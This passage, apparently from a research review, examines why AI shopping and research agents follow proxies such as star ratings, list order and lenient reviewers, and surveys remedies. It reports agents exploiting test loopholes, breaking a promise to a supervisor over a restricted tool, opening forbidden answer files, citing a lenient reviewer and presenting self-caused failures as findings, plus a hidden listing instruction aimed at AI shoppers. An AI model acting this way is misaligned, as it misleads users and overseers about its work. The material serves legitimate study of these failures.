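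Manić changed the order of the listings on every trip. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time when it was anywhere else, which agrees with the position effects in controlled shops. The rate also varied with the wording of the request. It was 53% when the shopper asked for the best value, 40% when the shopper asked for the very best, and 19% when the shopper stated no preference. Asking for value gives the agent a good reason to weigh price, and the fake had by far the lowest price.

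On the 2,916 trips without the fake, the listing with a 4.9-star rating got 78% of purchases and the one with a lower price got 16%. Manić concludes that the rating decides the purchase. That fits these trips, but the fake also had a far lower price and a huge number of reviews, so the test can't show which of its features attracted the models. The effect of asking for value suggests that price was one of them. Testing two more versions of the fake, one with an ordinary price and one with an ordinary rating, would help separate the causes.

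Another listing had a note, hidden from human shoppers, with an instruction for AI models to choose it. The models chose it on only 14 of 6,156 trips, all with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They may have passed over the listing because it had no other advantage, rather than because they recognised the note as a trick. They chose a listing with an award and no such note only 25 times on the trips without the fake.

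The models also may not have had decisive evidence against the fake. They couldn't read the reviews or look up the seller, so the only warning was that the numbers were too good to be true. Suppose a candle is worth $30 to the shopper. A real one at $24 leaves the shopper $6 better off. The $6 listing leaves the shopper $24 better off if it is genuine and $6 worse off if nothing arrives, so it is the better gamble if it has more than a 40% chance of being genuine. A perfect rating from 39,000 reviews at that price makes a chance that high hard to believe, and a missing Christmas present is a bigger loss than $6. Buying the fake was probably a mistake, but less clearly so than buying a dehumidifier that failed its inspection.

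#### Buying despite suspicion

The models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases they bought the fake anyway. The true number of doubts may be higher, because some of the models don't show their reasoning. Before buying a fake air fryer, Claude Sonnet wrote that the price "could be a trap, but nothing in the data points to that". The models asked the shopper a question in only 10 of the 315 cases, each time about the size of the slippers.

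A model that thinks a listing has a one-in-three chance of being fake can truthfully call it suspicious and still consider it the best choice. These cases therefore don't necessarily show a gap between what the model knows and what it does, although they look like one.

The models bought the fake in 43% of the cases where they voiced suspicion, compared with 37% of all trips that offered it. This comparison can't establish whether suspicion made a model more or less likely to buy, because some models voice more doubts than others and their overall rates of buying the fake range from 0 to 60%. The invented figures below show how misleading such a comparison can be.

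| | Trips with suspicion | Bought the fake | Trips without suspicion | Bought the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 50% | 160 | 70% |
| Model B | 20 | 0% | 340 | 10% |
| Both together | 220 | 45% | 500 | 29% |

In this example, each model buys the fake less often when it is suspicious. But most of the suspicious trips come from model A, which buys the fake often, so the combined figures make suspicion look harmful.

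Comparing trips by the same model with the same request and list order would remove part of the problem, but a model may still write mainly about deals it is likely to buy and leave out those it rejects at once. To measure the effect of suspicion, a tester could pick half the trips at random and, on those trips, instruct the models to assess each listing for fraud before buying.

Manić compares his result with a test in which Stanford researchers inserted small false details into questions about the day's news. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged the false detail 78% of the time but answered correctly only 46% of the time. Some of that difference may come from failures to find the right fact, which a correct answer also requires.

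### Three models with the same list from Shopify

Another test in Search Engine Journal used real products. The tester searched Shopify's catalogue once for each of six everyday products, including coffee beans and water bottles, and saved the top 20 results. The tester then gave each list 50 times to Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, with an instruction to pick one product and only the search words as the shopper's request. Each result included the product's title, shop, price, rating, number of reviews, a one-line summary and three features.

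The three models did not all share a favourite in any of the six searches, although each was fairly consistent. On average, Sonnet chose its favourite 94% of the time, Opus 89% and Haiku 67%. For coffee, Haiku and Sonnet favoured a dark roast that had the most reviews, 24,398. Opus chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50, on the grounds that this was the safest choice for someone with no stated preference. Across the six searches, Opus described its pick as "safe" or "safest" in 222 of its 300 explanations.

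None of these coffees is the wrong choice, since the shopper stated no preference. The water bottle is a better test of how the models used a signal. Shopify's catalogue gave one bottle a 5.0 rating from 447,221 reviews. Haiku picked it 45 times out of 50 and Sonnet picked it 39 times, while Opus always chose a different bottle with a 4.6 rating from 34,394 reviews. The seller's own page for the bottle rated 5.0 showed 6,537 reviews, and the catalogue's record for one colour showed a 4.2 rating from 1,674 reviews. The tester could not find out what the 447,221 figure counted.

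Haiku and Sonnet had no way to check the review count, so they did not ignore better evidence. But even a correct count of 447,221 should have added little to their confidence in the rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 star, the random error in an average of n ratings is about 1/√n stars, which is 0.012 for 6,537 reviews and 0.0015 for 447,221. Both are too small to matter to a shopper. Beyond a few thousand reviews, a higher count is mainly a sign of popularity, and it can't correct a rating biased by reviews that are fake or belong to another product.

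All of Haiku's explanations for this bottle included the 447,221 reviews, as did 33 of Sonnet's 39. But the tester never changed the number. A simple matched control would have replaced it with 6,537 and left the rest of the list unchanged.

The tester varied the order in eight searches for skincare products. Each model received the list ten times in its original order and ten times in reverse, which moved the catalogue's top product from first to last. Across the eight searches, Haiku picked that product 28 times out of 80 in the original order and 11 times out of 80 in reverse, while Sonnet picked it 15 and 11 times. Most of the effect came from a few searches. In the search for a mineral sunscreen, all three models almost stopped picking the top product once it was last, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

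### Failures inside companies

Companies can observe their own systems for months, but their accounts are hard for outsiders to check. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure in systems that handle around a billion events a day.

Pandey uses the term "proxy goal convergence" for what happened in a system that ranked content. Its stated goal was to show people relevant and useful items, but it learned to get clicks. Clicks rose while retention and users' trust declined, and the content became more sensational and repetitive. Each round of training strengthened the pattern, because people's clicks on such items became data for the next round. The operators detected the problem after several weeks, partly by checking whether items with many clicks also had high long-term value.

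Like the onion-ordering experiment, this is a case of reward hacking, and Pandey does not describe the ranking system as a language-model agent.

Two of the other failures are closer to a single decision. In one, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out and returned old or default values in the correct format. The next step treated these values as complete, and wrong approvals rose slightly for one group of requests. The system used correct formatting as a proxy for correct content, much as in Kraishan's experiment with faulty tools.

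One access-control system gave different answers to the same question depending on whether it arrived as ordinary language with some background text or as structured fields. Engineers found the problem by replaying matched pairs of requests in both forms. The difference may have come from the format, the background text, or both.

Pandey also describes a risk-scoring system that made correct decisions, which a separate explanation tool attributed to geography. When engineers altered the geographic information, the risk scores hardly changed. An auditor who trusted the explanations would have wrongly reported that the system relied on a proxy.

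The account comes from one independent researcher and includes no raw data on these cases, so it is useful mainly as a list of possible failures, not as evidence of how common they are.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents used in the company's own research completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. An agent can fail at any of these tasks without relying on a proxy, for example because it can't write the code.

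### Agents that do research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standards it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

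*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from that round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

An empty answer is often a sign that a model could not solve a problem, so Astra may have treated the empty answers as a proxy for lack of ability. Astra had set the limit itself, so it had information that pointed to the real cause. But the mistake doesn't show whether Astra had connected the limit with the empty answers. If it had not, it misunderstood the evidence rather than knowingly deciding against it.

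*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a further trial with six models, none of which met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Relying on a first attempt resembles the early stopping in CAVEAT, but the trial did not test why the models stopped. They may have taken a finished-looking draft as a sign of good work, or they may have been unable to produce anything better.

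Epoch's scores are a poor estimate of how often agents fail at its work overall. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

#### The most favourable reviewer

The closest match to the dehumidifier case comes from a trial of open-ended research, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, thousands of dollars to spend and web access. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

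R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes research agents that could have their drafts reviewed by a second agent and several outside tools. On one of the papers, the second agent never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision. The outside tools disagreed, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. The research agents gave this tool too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

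A favourable review is a reasonable proxy for a good paper, but the agents also had less favourable reviews that raised many of the objections the human experts later made. Despite this good evidence that their papers were weak, the agents acted as if the papers were nearly ready. They responded mainly by adding caveats and kept to the same line of research.

It is less certain that the lenient review caused this. The agents may have been unable to fix the problems, in which case they would have submitted much the same papers without the review. The researchers could test this by repeating the last few days of the project without the lenient tool.

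The agents may have relied on another proxy earlier in the project. They proposed some ideas that impressed the experts but soon dropped them after tests on low-quality or synthetic data. Such tests are quick and easy to run but can be a poor guide to whether an idea will work. The trial covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

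### From a model to a finished product

The evidence that agents in everyday use rely on proxy signals comes mainly from tests of their underlying models. Manić points out that the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps may add their own checks. An app that refused to buy from unknown sellers could avoid nearly all of his fake deals, even if its model bought the fake on half of its shopping trips.

The harness strongly affected some results in ShellBench, a test of agents on everyday tasks. UA.News reports in *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* that GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi and worse in Claude Code. Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model usually had a larger effect than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models. The testers did not cover the harnesses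 of the consumer products Muse, Dots and Claude Duet, so the results may not apply to those products. The Shopify test results may not apply to other harnesses either, since the tester ran the three models through Claude Code with its default settings.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial with real purchases, agents for 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*. One agent bought its owner a snowboard that the owner already had. This was clearly a bad purchase, but the agent may have made it because it did not know about the first snowboard. Nobody varied the listings to see which details the agents relied on.

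Companies that run shopping agents have records of far more purchases, but the records may not show whether the agents chose well. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. The hotel is the best choice for both, so the company's records of the two bookings are identical.

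Suppose the company wants to know whether soundproofing would be a better investment than transport links. In numbers taken from another of Gupta's examples, choosing soundproofing gives guests who want quiet a gain of 0.5 and guests who want to be near a meeting a loss of 0.3. If agents for both groups book the hotel 80% of the time, the company cannot tell from the bookings how many guests belong to each group. The average effect could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, and more bookings would not narrow the range.

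Gupta also tested the problem with GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano on synthetic tasks. In a follow-up with nine comparisons per model, records of the agents' choices alone settled none of the comparisons. When the models also reported the customer's most important preference, the records settled three of the nine.

Research on proxies faces the same difficulty. To find out whether an agent booked a hotel because of its four-star rating, a company would have to store the request and everything the agent read, then replay the decision with a different star rating.

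## Theory and training studies on why agents follow proxies

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether a rating, badge or list position changes an agent's choice, but few tested why. At least five causes are plausible, and several could affect the same purchase.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Relevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Habits learned from human text and choices | Agents share people's biases, even before anyone trains them with rewards | Comparisons with people in simulated shops and games |
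| Training that rewards cheap signals of success | Reliance grows during training and follows whatever the grader accepts | Training experiments on coding and honesty |
| The cost of further search | Agents rely less on proxies when information is free, and stop once they have read it | Tool-Lab, and searches in fictional documents |
| The pull of prominent items in the context | A prominent detail changes the answer even when the agent knows better | Shuffled lists, and questions with distracting numbers |
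| Requests that leave the target unstated | Clear criteria make agents rely less on proxies | ACES, Tool-Lab and CAVEAT |

Language models learn from text in which people recommend top-rated products, so they may have learned to favour such products from it. Comparisons with people only partly support this. Both people and models favoured default baskets in the game with hidden cells, but models followed misleading highlights more often, and the agents in ABxLab responded to ratings far more strongly than the people did. This doesn't rule out human text as the source, since people may write about ratings more than they act on them. A better test would give the same shopping task to a model before and after the later stages of its training. None of the shopping experiments described so far did this.

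The cost of search explains some reliance on proxies well. In Tool-Lab, agents compared unit prices much less often when each request for information cost money. But cost should stop mattering once an agent has the information, so it probably doesn't explain why some models in the fictional-document tests opened the right document and still gave the wrong answer most of the time.

Unstated targets also explain only part of the problem. In ACES, the badge lost its influence when the prompt mentioned that the user was price sensitive. But in CAVEAT, steering still worked even though the requests were far more precise, and agents treated the order in which users listed their preferences as an order of priority.

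### When stronger selection does harm

The theoretical work mostly concerns what happens after an agent or a developer has adopted a proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n, a common method in which a language model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

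Best-of-n selection picks the candidate with the highest score out of n, using the score as a proxy for quality. Increasing n raises the winner's score, but it also makes that score more likely to overstate the winner's quality, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. Khalaf and colleagues define a hacking threshold as the strength of selection beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

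The same mathematics can describe an agent that looks at n random listings and buys the one with the highest rating. Let x be a listing's rank by rating, from 0 for the lowest in the catalogue to 1 for the highest, and suppose its quality is x − x⁵⁰. Quality then rises with the rating through most of the catalogue but drops steeply in the top few percent, where many listings are fake. The average quality of the agent's purchase is

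n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 50).

| Listings compared (n) | Average rank of the purchase | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The agent does best when it compares seven listings. If it compares 50, it does no better than an agent that buys at random.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Harm is therefore not inevitable for every proxy, although the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". In the earlier example of kettles with equally noisy ratings, comparing more kettles keeps improving the average purchase, although by less each time.

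An agent can't find the threshold from ratings alone, because it needs some independent measure of quality.

### When a proxy leaves something out

Neth studies subset proxies with a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, an agent divides limited resources among several features, each with a lowest possible value, to maximise a proxy that depends on only some of them. Any resources given to an omitted feature could have raised the proxy instead, so in the long run all the omitted features fall to their lowest values.

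Whether this does harm depends on how much the omitted features matter. Suppose a manufacturer designs laptops for agents that sort only by battery life. Let x ≥ 0 be battery life and y ≥ 0 be durability. The budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and users value x + y. The best design for users has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising battery life alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. The numbers come from Neth's example about happiness and beauty.

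Neth's first condition, Minimal Balance, holds if every best outcome keeps at least one omitted feature above its lowest value. The laptop example meets this condition, so maximising battery life cannot produce the best laptop. It may still leave users better off. If the manufacturer started with x and y both at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25.

A stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature starts above its lowest value, and that every possible design with that feature at its lowest value is worse than the starting design. If the manufacturer starts with x and y both at 3, this condition holds, and the total falls from 6 to 4.25.

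Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a different condition, called Compactness. Neth objects that Compactness guarantees harm only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and that it excludes any case with a limit on how bad things can get.

In the example, the best design beats the proxy's design by about 2.4, so measuring and maximising what users value is worthwhile if the resources it takes are worth less than that.

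Neth's results concern the long run and assume that somebody can trade one feature for another. They apply better to manufacturers who redesign products for agents than to an agent making a single purchase. An agent that buys one laptop from a fixed list cannot make it less durable, and the laptop with the longest battery life may also be sturdy.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

Neither of these theories explains how a model would acquire the habit of following a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose an explanation that they call the proxy compression hypothesis. It has three parts:

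- **Compression:** Developers reduce everything they want from an answer to a simple score, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. A valid proof and a convincing fake are one example.
- **Amplification:** Training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score most cheaply.
- **Co-adaptation:** When the scoring also changes during training, the model adapts to it, and the two may settle on shared blind spots.

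Under this hypothesis, a model that shops for users could learn to rely on star ratings. Suppose graders read an agent's explanation of its purchase but cannot test the product. They may give the same score to an agent that studied two inspection reports and to one that only mentioned a 4.8-star rating. The second agent did less work for that score, so training would tend to favour its approach. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a model will rely less on star ratings if its graders know which product lasted longer.

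Wang and colleagues developed the hypothesis in a survey of existing research, and it is broad enough to fit many results after the fact. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Vansh Wahi points out that compression alone does not prove that a model will exploit a score. A single number can rank answers perfectly, and overstating every answer's score by the same amount does not change which answer is chosen. Harm can occur only if an error ranks a worse answer above a better one and the optimisation method can reach the worse answer.

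Wahi also describes a case in which the model itself did not change, but an automatic revision to a prompt raised the rate at which a judging model approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A harness can therefore come to rely on proxies even if nobody retrains the model inside it.

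### Models that learn what a flawed test accepts

Training experiments can test whether rewards create this reliance, because researchers control what the grader accepts. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes. One let the model return an object that compares as equal to anything, and so pass every comparison without solving the problem. The researchers also ran a complete set of tests, whose results did not affect the reward.

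The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% near training step 100 and then fell to 12%. Khalaf and colleagues describe the same rise and fall as selection gets stronger.

The model learned about the tests well before it regularly exploited them. By about step 47 it could often predict what they would accept, and by about step 103 it could often explain how to exploit them. It began to exploit them frequently around step 164.

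The model's judgment of the exploits also changed. Beigi and colleagues asked it about a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but did not work. At step 40, its reasoning treated them as correct in 82% of cases and as wrong in 11%. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. The researchers could judge only what the model wrote, so they could not tell whether the early answers were honest mistakes or convenient excuses.

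The researchers changed the tests partway through training to see whether the model's exploits followed the reward. When they closed two loopholes, the model moved to the third, which then accounted for 85 to 91% of its exploits. When they switched to the complete tests, exploits fell from 40% of solutions to 6% within 20 steps. But the model could still recognise the loopholes. When they restored the flawed tests, exploits reached 25% of solutions in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

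These results strongly support the prediction that agents rely on whatever the grader accepts, at least for code and known loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models also often learned to exploit flaws in four other training games, one of which used a proxy metric.

### Models that side with their grader

A model that has learned to satisfy one flawed test may not try to satisfy graders in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this broader tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call it reward seeking, meaning that a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

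A model that behaves well may be doing what its developers want or what its grader rewards, and the two are usually the same. In one study, researchers separated them by training two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the copies' behavior differs in line with what each learned about the grader, the model is reward seeking.

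They applied this method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
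|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also used beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the growing effect was specific to the grader.

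The invented documents may have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The results also come from a single training run and unreleased versions of the model.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Reward seeking may therefore depend on the amount or kind of training a model receives.

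#### Why varied training may favour reward seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to satisfy the grader. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis.

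As a simplified example, suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and a strategy's weight in the model's choices grows by 1% each round it earns a reward. Reward seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of a narrow trick. If all the training takes place in one environment, both strategies earn a reward in every round and grow about 21,000-fold, so reward seeking still has a thousandth of the trick's weight.

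If the same 1,000 rounds cover ten environments that each require a different trick, each trick earns rewards in only 100 rounds and its weight grows 2.7-fold. Reward seeking works in all ten, so its weight still grows 21,000-fold and ends at nearly eight times that of any single trick.

The same reasoning might apply to star ratings. Choosing the top-rated option works fairly well for kettles, hotels and headphones, whereas knowing how to judge a kettle helps only with kettles. Varied training could therefore teach a model to rely on ratings more than on product knowledge, even if the model never thinks about its grader. The experiments on o3 and Olmo did not test this, because they measured sensitivity to graders, not ratings.

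### The pull of a prominent detail

Prominent details can also mislead a model when no reward is at stake. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who wants to wash their car, lives 50 metres from the car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive. Several models recommended walking because the distance is short. Distance is usually a good guide to whether walking makes sense, but it is a misleading proxy here because the car has to be at the car wash.

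The researchers built 1,145 questions in which some basic fact makes the plan impossible, but each question includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. One type involves an unsuitable tool, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of questions. Eight of the models did so in less than 30%.

Some models noticed the problem and proceeded anyway. With the slotted spoon, for example, a model might mention the holes and then calculate how many trips the user needs. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but proceeded in 44.0% of questions and avoided the trap in 27.1%, so it proceeded in about 62% of the cases where it noticed the problem. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share was about 20%. Wu and colleagues report a higher share for GLM-5.1 (86.2%) because they exclude questions where it objected immediately.

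The researchers then took questions that four of the models had answered in this way and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time, so in most of these cases the models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it.

Models also did worse on questions with more distracting numbers. That fits the idea that prominent details draw models away from what they know, but questions with more numbers may also be harder for other reasons. Removing the numbers from the same questions would test this idea better. A model may also have continued because it thought the user wanted a calculation despite the obvious flaw.

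The 54.8% figure is a poor estimate of how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that had already fooled a strong model. The questions also required a written answer rather than a search or a purchase. The results are most relevant to the dehumidifier case as evidence that a model can know a decisive fact and still answer as if it did not.

### Agents that knowingly take a shortcut

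An agent that recommends walking to the car wash has probably made a mistake. In other cases, an agent does something it knows is wrong because it will get a better score. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It gave nine agents ten kinds of task, most of which contained a planted clue to a forbidden shortcut. In one, the agent had to work out where a photograph was taken from what was visible in it, but the image's hidden data pointed to a file with the answer. Trying to read the file counted as cheating, but noticing the clue did not.

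Average cheating scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Part of each score comes from a separate test of whether the agent shifted its forecasts towards the user's opinions.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checker rejected seven designs, the agent found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it should not look at or copy the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action. This is unusually clear evidence of a gap between what an agent knows and what it does.

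Adding the reminder "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's average score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. The reminder contains no information about whether the copied answer is good, so a mistaken belief about the answer's quality cannot explain Astra's drop. Astra may have known that it was cheating, or it may not have realised that the task ruled out the shortcut.

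The cheating rates partly reflect the design of the tasks, several of which agents could not pass honestly. For example, the protein checker accepted only the planted sequences, and a jigsaw checker rejected the true number of pieces. Agents have less reason to cheat when they can succeed honestly, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work.

### Whether score-seeking explains misplaced trust in a rating

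CheatBench and the o3 experiments show that some models knowingly pursue a score. This motive would explain why an agent buys the dehumidifier with more stars only if the agent believes that a grader prefers highly rated products.

The two explanations predict different behaviour in the dehumidifier case, where machine A has more stars and machine B lasts longer.

| Test | Agent that mistakes stars for durability | Agent that wants a grader's approval |
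|---|---|---|
| Ask which machine will last longer | Names A | Names B, if it answers honestly |
| Tell it that the star ratings are fake | Buys B | Still buys A if it thinks the grader goes by stars |
| Tell it that the grader will check durability | Still buys A | Buys B |

Researchers could run the last of these tests with Højmark and colleagues' method. They would teach one copy of a shopping agent that graders reward buying the top-rated product, and teach another copy that graders reward buying the most durable one. If both copies bought A equally often, seeking reward from graders could not be the main reason they chose it.

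Training may still be responsible for the mistake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model can exploit a score without seeking reward, and vice versa. For example, a model can learn to skip every difficult test in a programming task without thinking about how its work will be graded. Similarly, rewards could teach a shopping agent to trust star ratings even while it is trying to find the best product.

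The coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues suggests that an agent misled by a proxy can later come to follow it knowingly. The model first described broken solutions as correct. After more training on the same flawed tests, it admitted that such solutions were wrong but still submitted them. A shopping agent that developed this way might at first buy machine A because it trusted the star ratings, and later buy it despite knowing that machine B would last longer.

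## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy, mostly in simulated shops and simple games: giving the agent a stricter procedure, training it differently, letting it reason for longer, and changing the options it sees. A good result can be misleading if researchers tested the remedy only on the failures it was designed to fix. A remedy may also stop working once sellers learn to get around it.

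### A procedure for searching and checking

Li and colleagues built CAVEAT-Harness to correct the three mistakes they had found in their simulated marketplaces, where agents stopped searching too early, added priorities and settled on misread facts. It adds two parts to an ordinary web-browsing harness: a fixed description of the task and a tool for checking the decision. The agent works through these steps:

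1. Before browsing, it turns the user's request into a list of hard requirements and preferences. The list includes a priority only if the user stated one, and it stays the same throughout the task.
2. While browsing, it keeps searching after it finds an acceptable product, and it treats each important fact as known, unknown or conflicting.
3. It rules out a product only if the product fails a hard requirement, or if another product is at least as good on every preference and better on at least one.
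4. Before buying, it can submit the remaining candidates to the checking tool, with a quotation from the page that shows how many results there were. Unknown or conflicting facts about the user's criteria block the purchase.
5. After approval, it confirms that the product on the screen is the one the tool approved.

An agent might choose better simply because it spends longer on the task. The researchers therefore also tested a version that put the same principles in the prompt but left out the fixed list and the checking tool. The table shows how often agents bought the best product in steered marketplaces and how much longer they took than with the ordinary harness.

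| Set-up | GPT-5.6-Terra, about 70 products | GPT-5.6-Sol, 2,112 products | Running time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 11.7% | 0% | 1× | 1× |
| Principles in the prompt | 30.0% | 13.3% | 2.2× | 1.9× |
| CAVEAT-Harness | 66.7% | 80.0% | 2.6× | 2.3× |

The prompt took nearly as much extra time as the harness but helped much less, so most of the gain came from the fixed list and the tool. Sol's 80% is close to the 90% it achieved in the same catalogues without steering.

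Most of the harness's benefit came from the checking tool. On the large catalogues, Sol attempted each of the five tasks three times. It bought the best product in 10 of the 15 episodes (66.7%) with the tool alone, 1 (6.7%) with the fixed list alone, and 12 with the full harness. The full harness's two extra successes over the tool alone could easily be due to chance. But the large catalogues are a poor test of the fixed list, because an agent that remembers the user's preferences perfectly can still stop on the first page. The trajectories suggest that having the tool available led agents to search more widely before they used it.

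#### How much the harness depends on CAVEAT

Li and colleagues designed the harness after studying failures in CAVEAT, and they also tested it there. Their only test outside the general retail shop used four tasks in the lodging marketplace, where Terra's successes rose from 2 to 6 out of 12. That marketplace was also part of the pool from which they had drawn trajectories to study.

The rule for excluding products also suits CAVEAT unusually well, because CAVEAT always has a product that is best on every preference, so the rule eventually leaves one candidate. Where no product is best on every preference, the rule leaves several. Suppose laptop A weighs 1.2 kg and runs for 12 hours, laptop B weighs 1.4 kg and runs for 10, and laptop C weighs 1.0 kg and runs for 8. The agent can exclude B, because A is lighter and runs longer, but it must keep both A and C, because C is lighter and A runs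 longer. In a real shop the rule might leave dozens of products, and an agent that did not ask the user might choose among them by star rating. A more specific request would help, as it did in Tool-Lab.

CAVEAT's marketplaces did not adapt to the harness, and Li and colleagues leave that case for future work. A platform could respond by hiding the number of results, loading products endlessly as the agent scrolls, or limiting how fast agents can open pages. CAVEAT's sites already showed a robot check to visitors who made 12 requests in 10 seconds or 80 in five minutes, but only about 1% of episodes triggered it. Sellers could also add hundreds of nearly identical listings for the agent to work through.

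The harness also offers little protection against false information, because the tool checks the decision against what the marketplace displays. An agent looking for the cheapest scented candle could pass every check and still buy the $6 fake from Manić's test.

### Checking facts before acting

A company could adapt the Evidence Ledger, the scoring software in *From Evidence to Action*, into a similar safeguard for refunds and other business tasks. The safeguard could block a refund until the agent had confirmed that the specific charge was a duplicate, was still refundable and had the stated amount. But Lin and colleagues used the ledger only to score agents, which never saw it, so their results do not show whether it would prevent mistakes. Someone would also have to list the facts required for each kind of action. The safeguard could still allow mistakes based on false records, because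 the ledger tracks where a fact came from, not whether it is true.

The researchers tested some simpler changes. In 43 cases that called for a single action, they made a decisive record unavailable. They then either showed the agent the other relevant results directly or had the requester state that the missing record was satisfactory. The table shows how many of the 43 times each agent acted anyway.

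| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Other results put in front of the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester states that the record is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Presenting the other results seemed to help, but only Qwen's improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain. A warning that missing evidence does not make an action safe had no clear effect on any of the three agents. Agents were most cautious when the requester assured them that the record was fine. The assurance may have drawn their attention to the missing record or seemed suspicious. If it drew their attention, a reminder that names the missing record might work better than a general warning.

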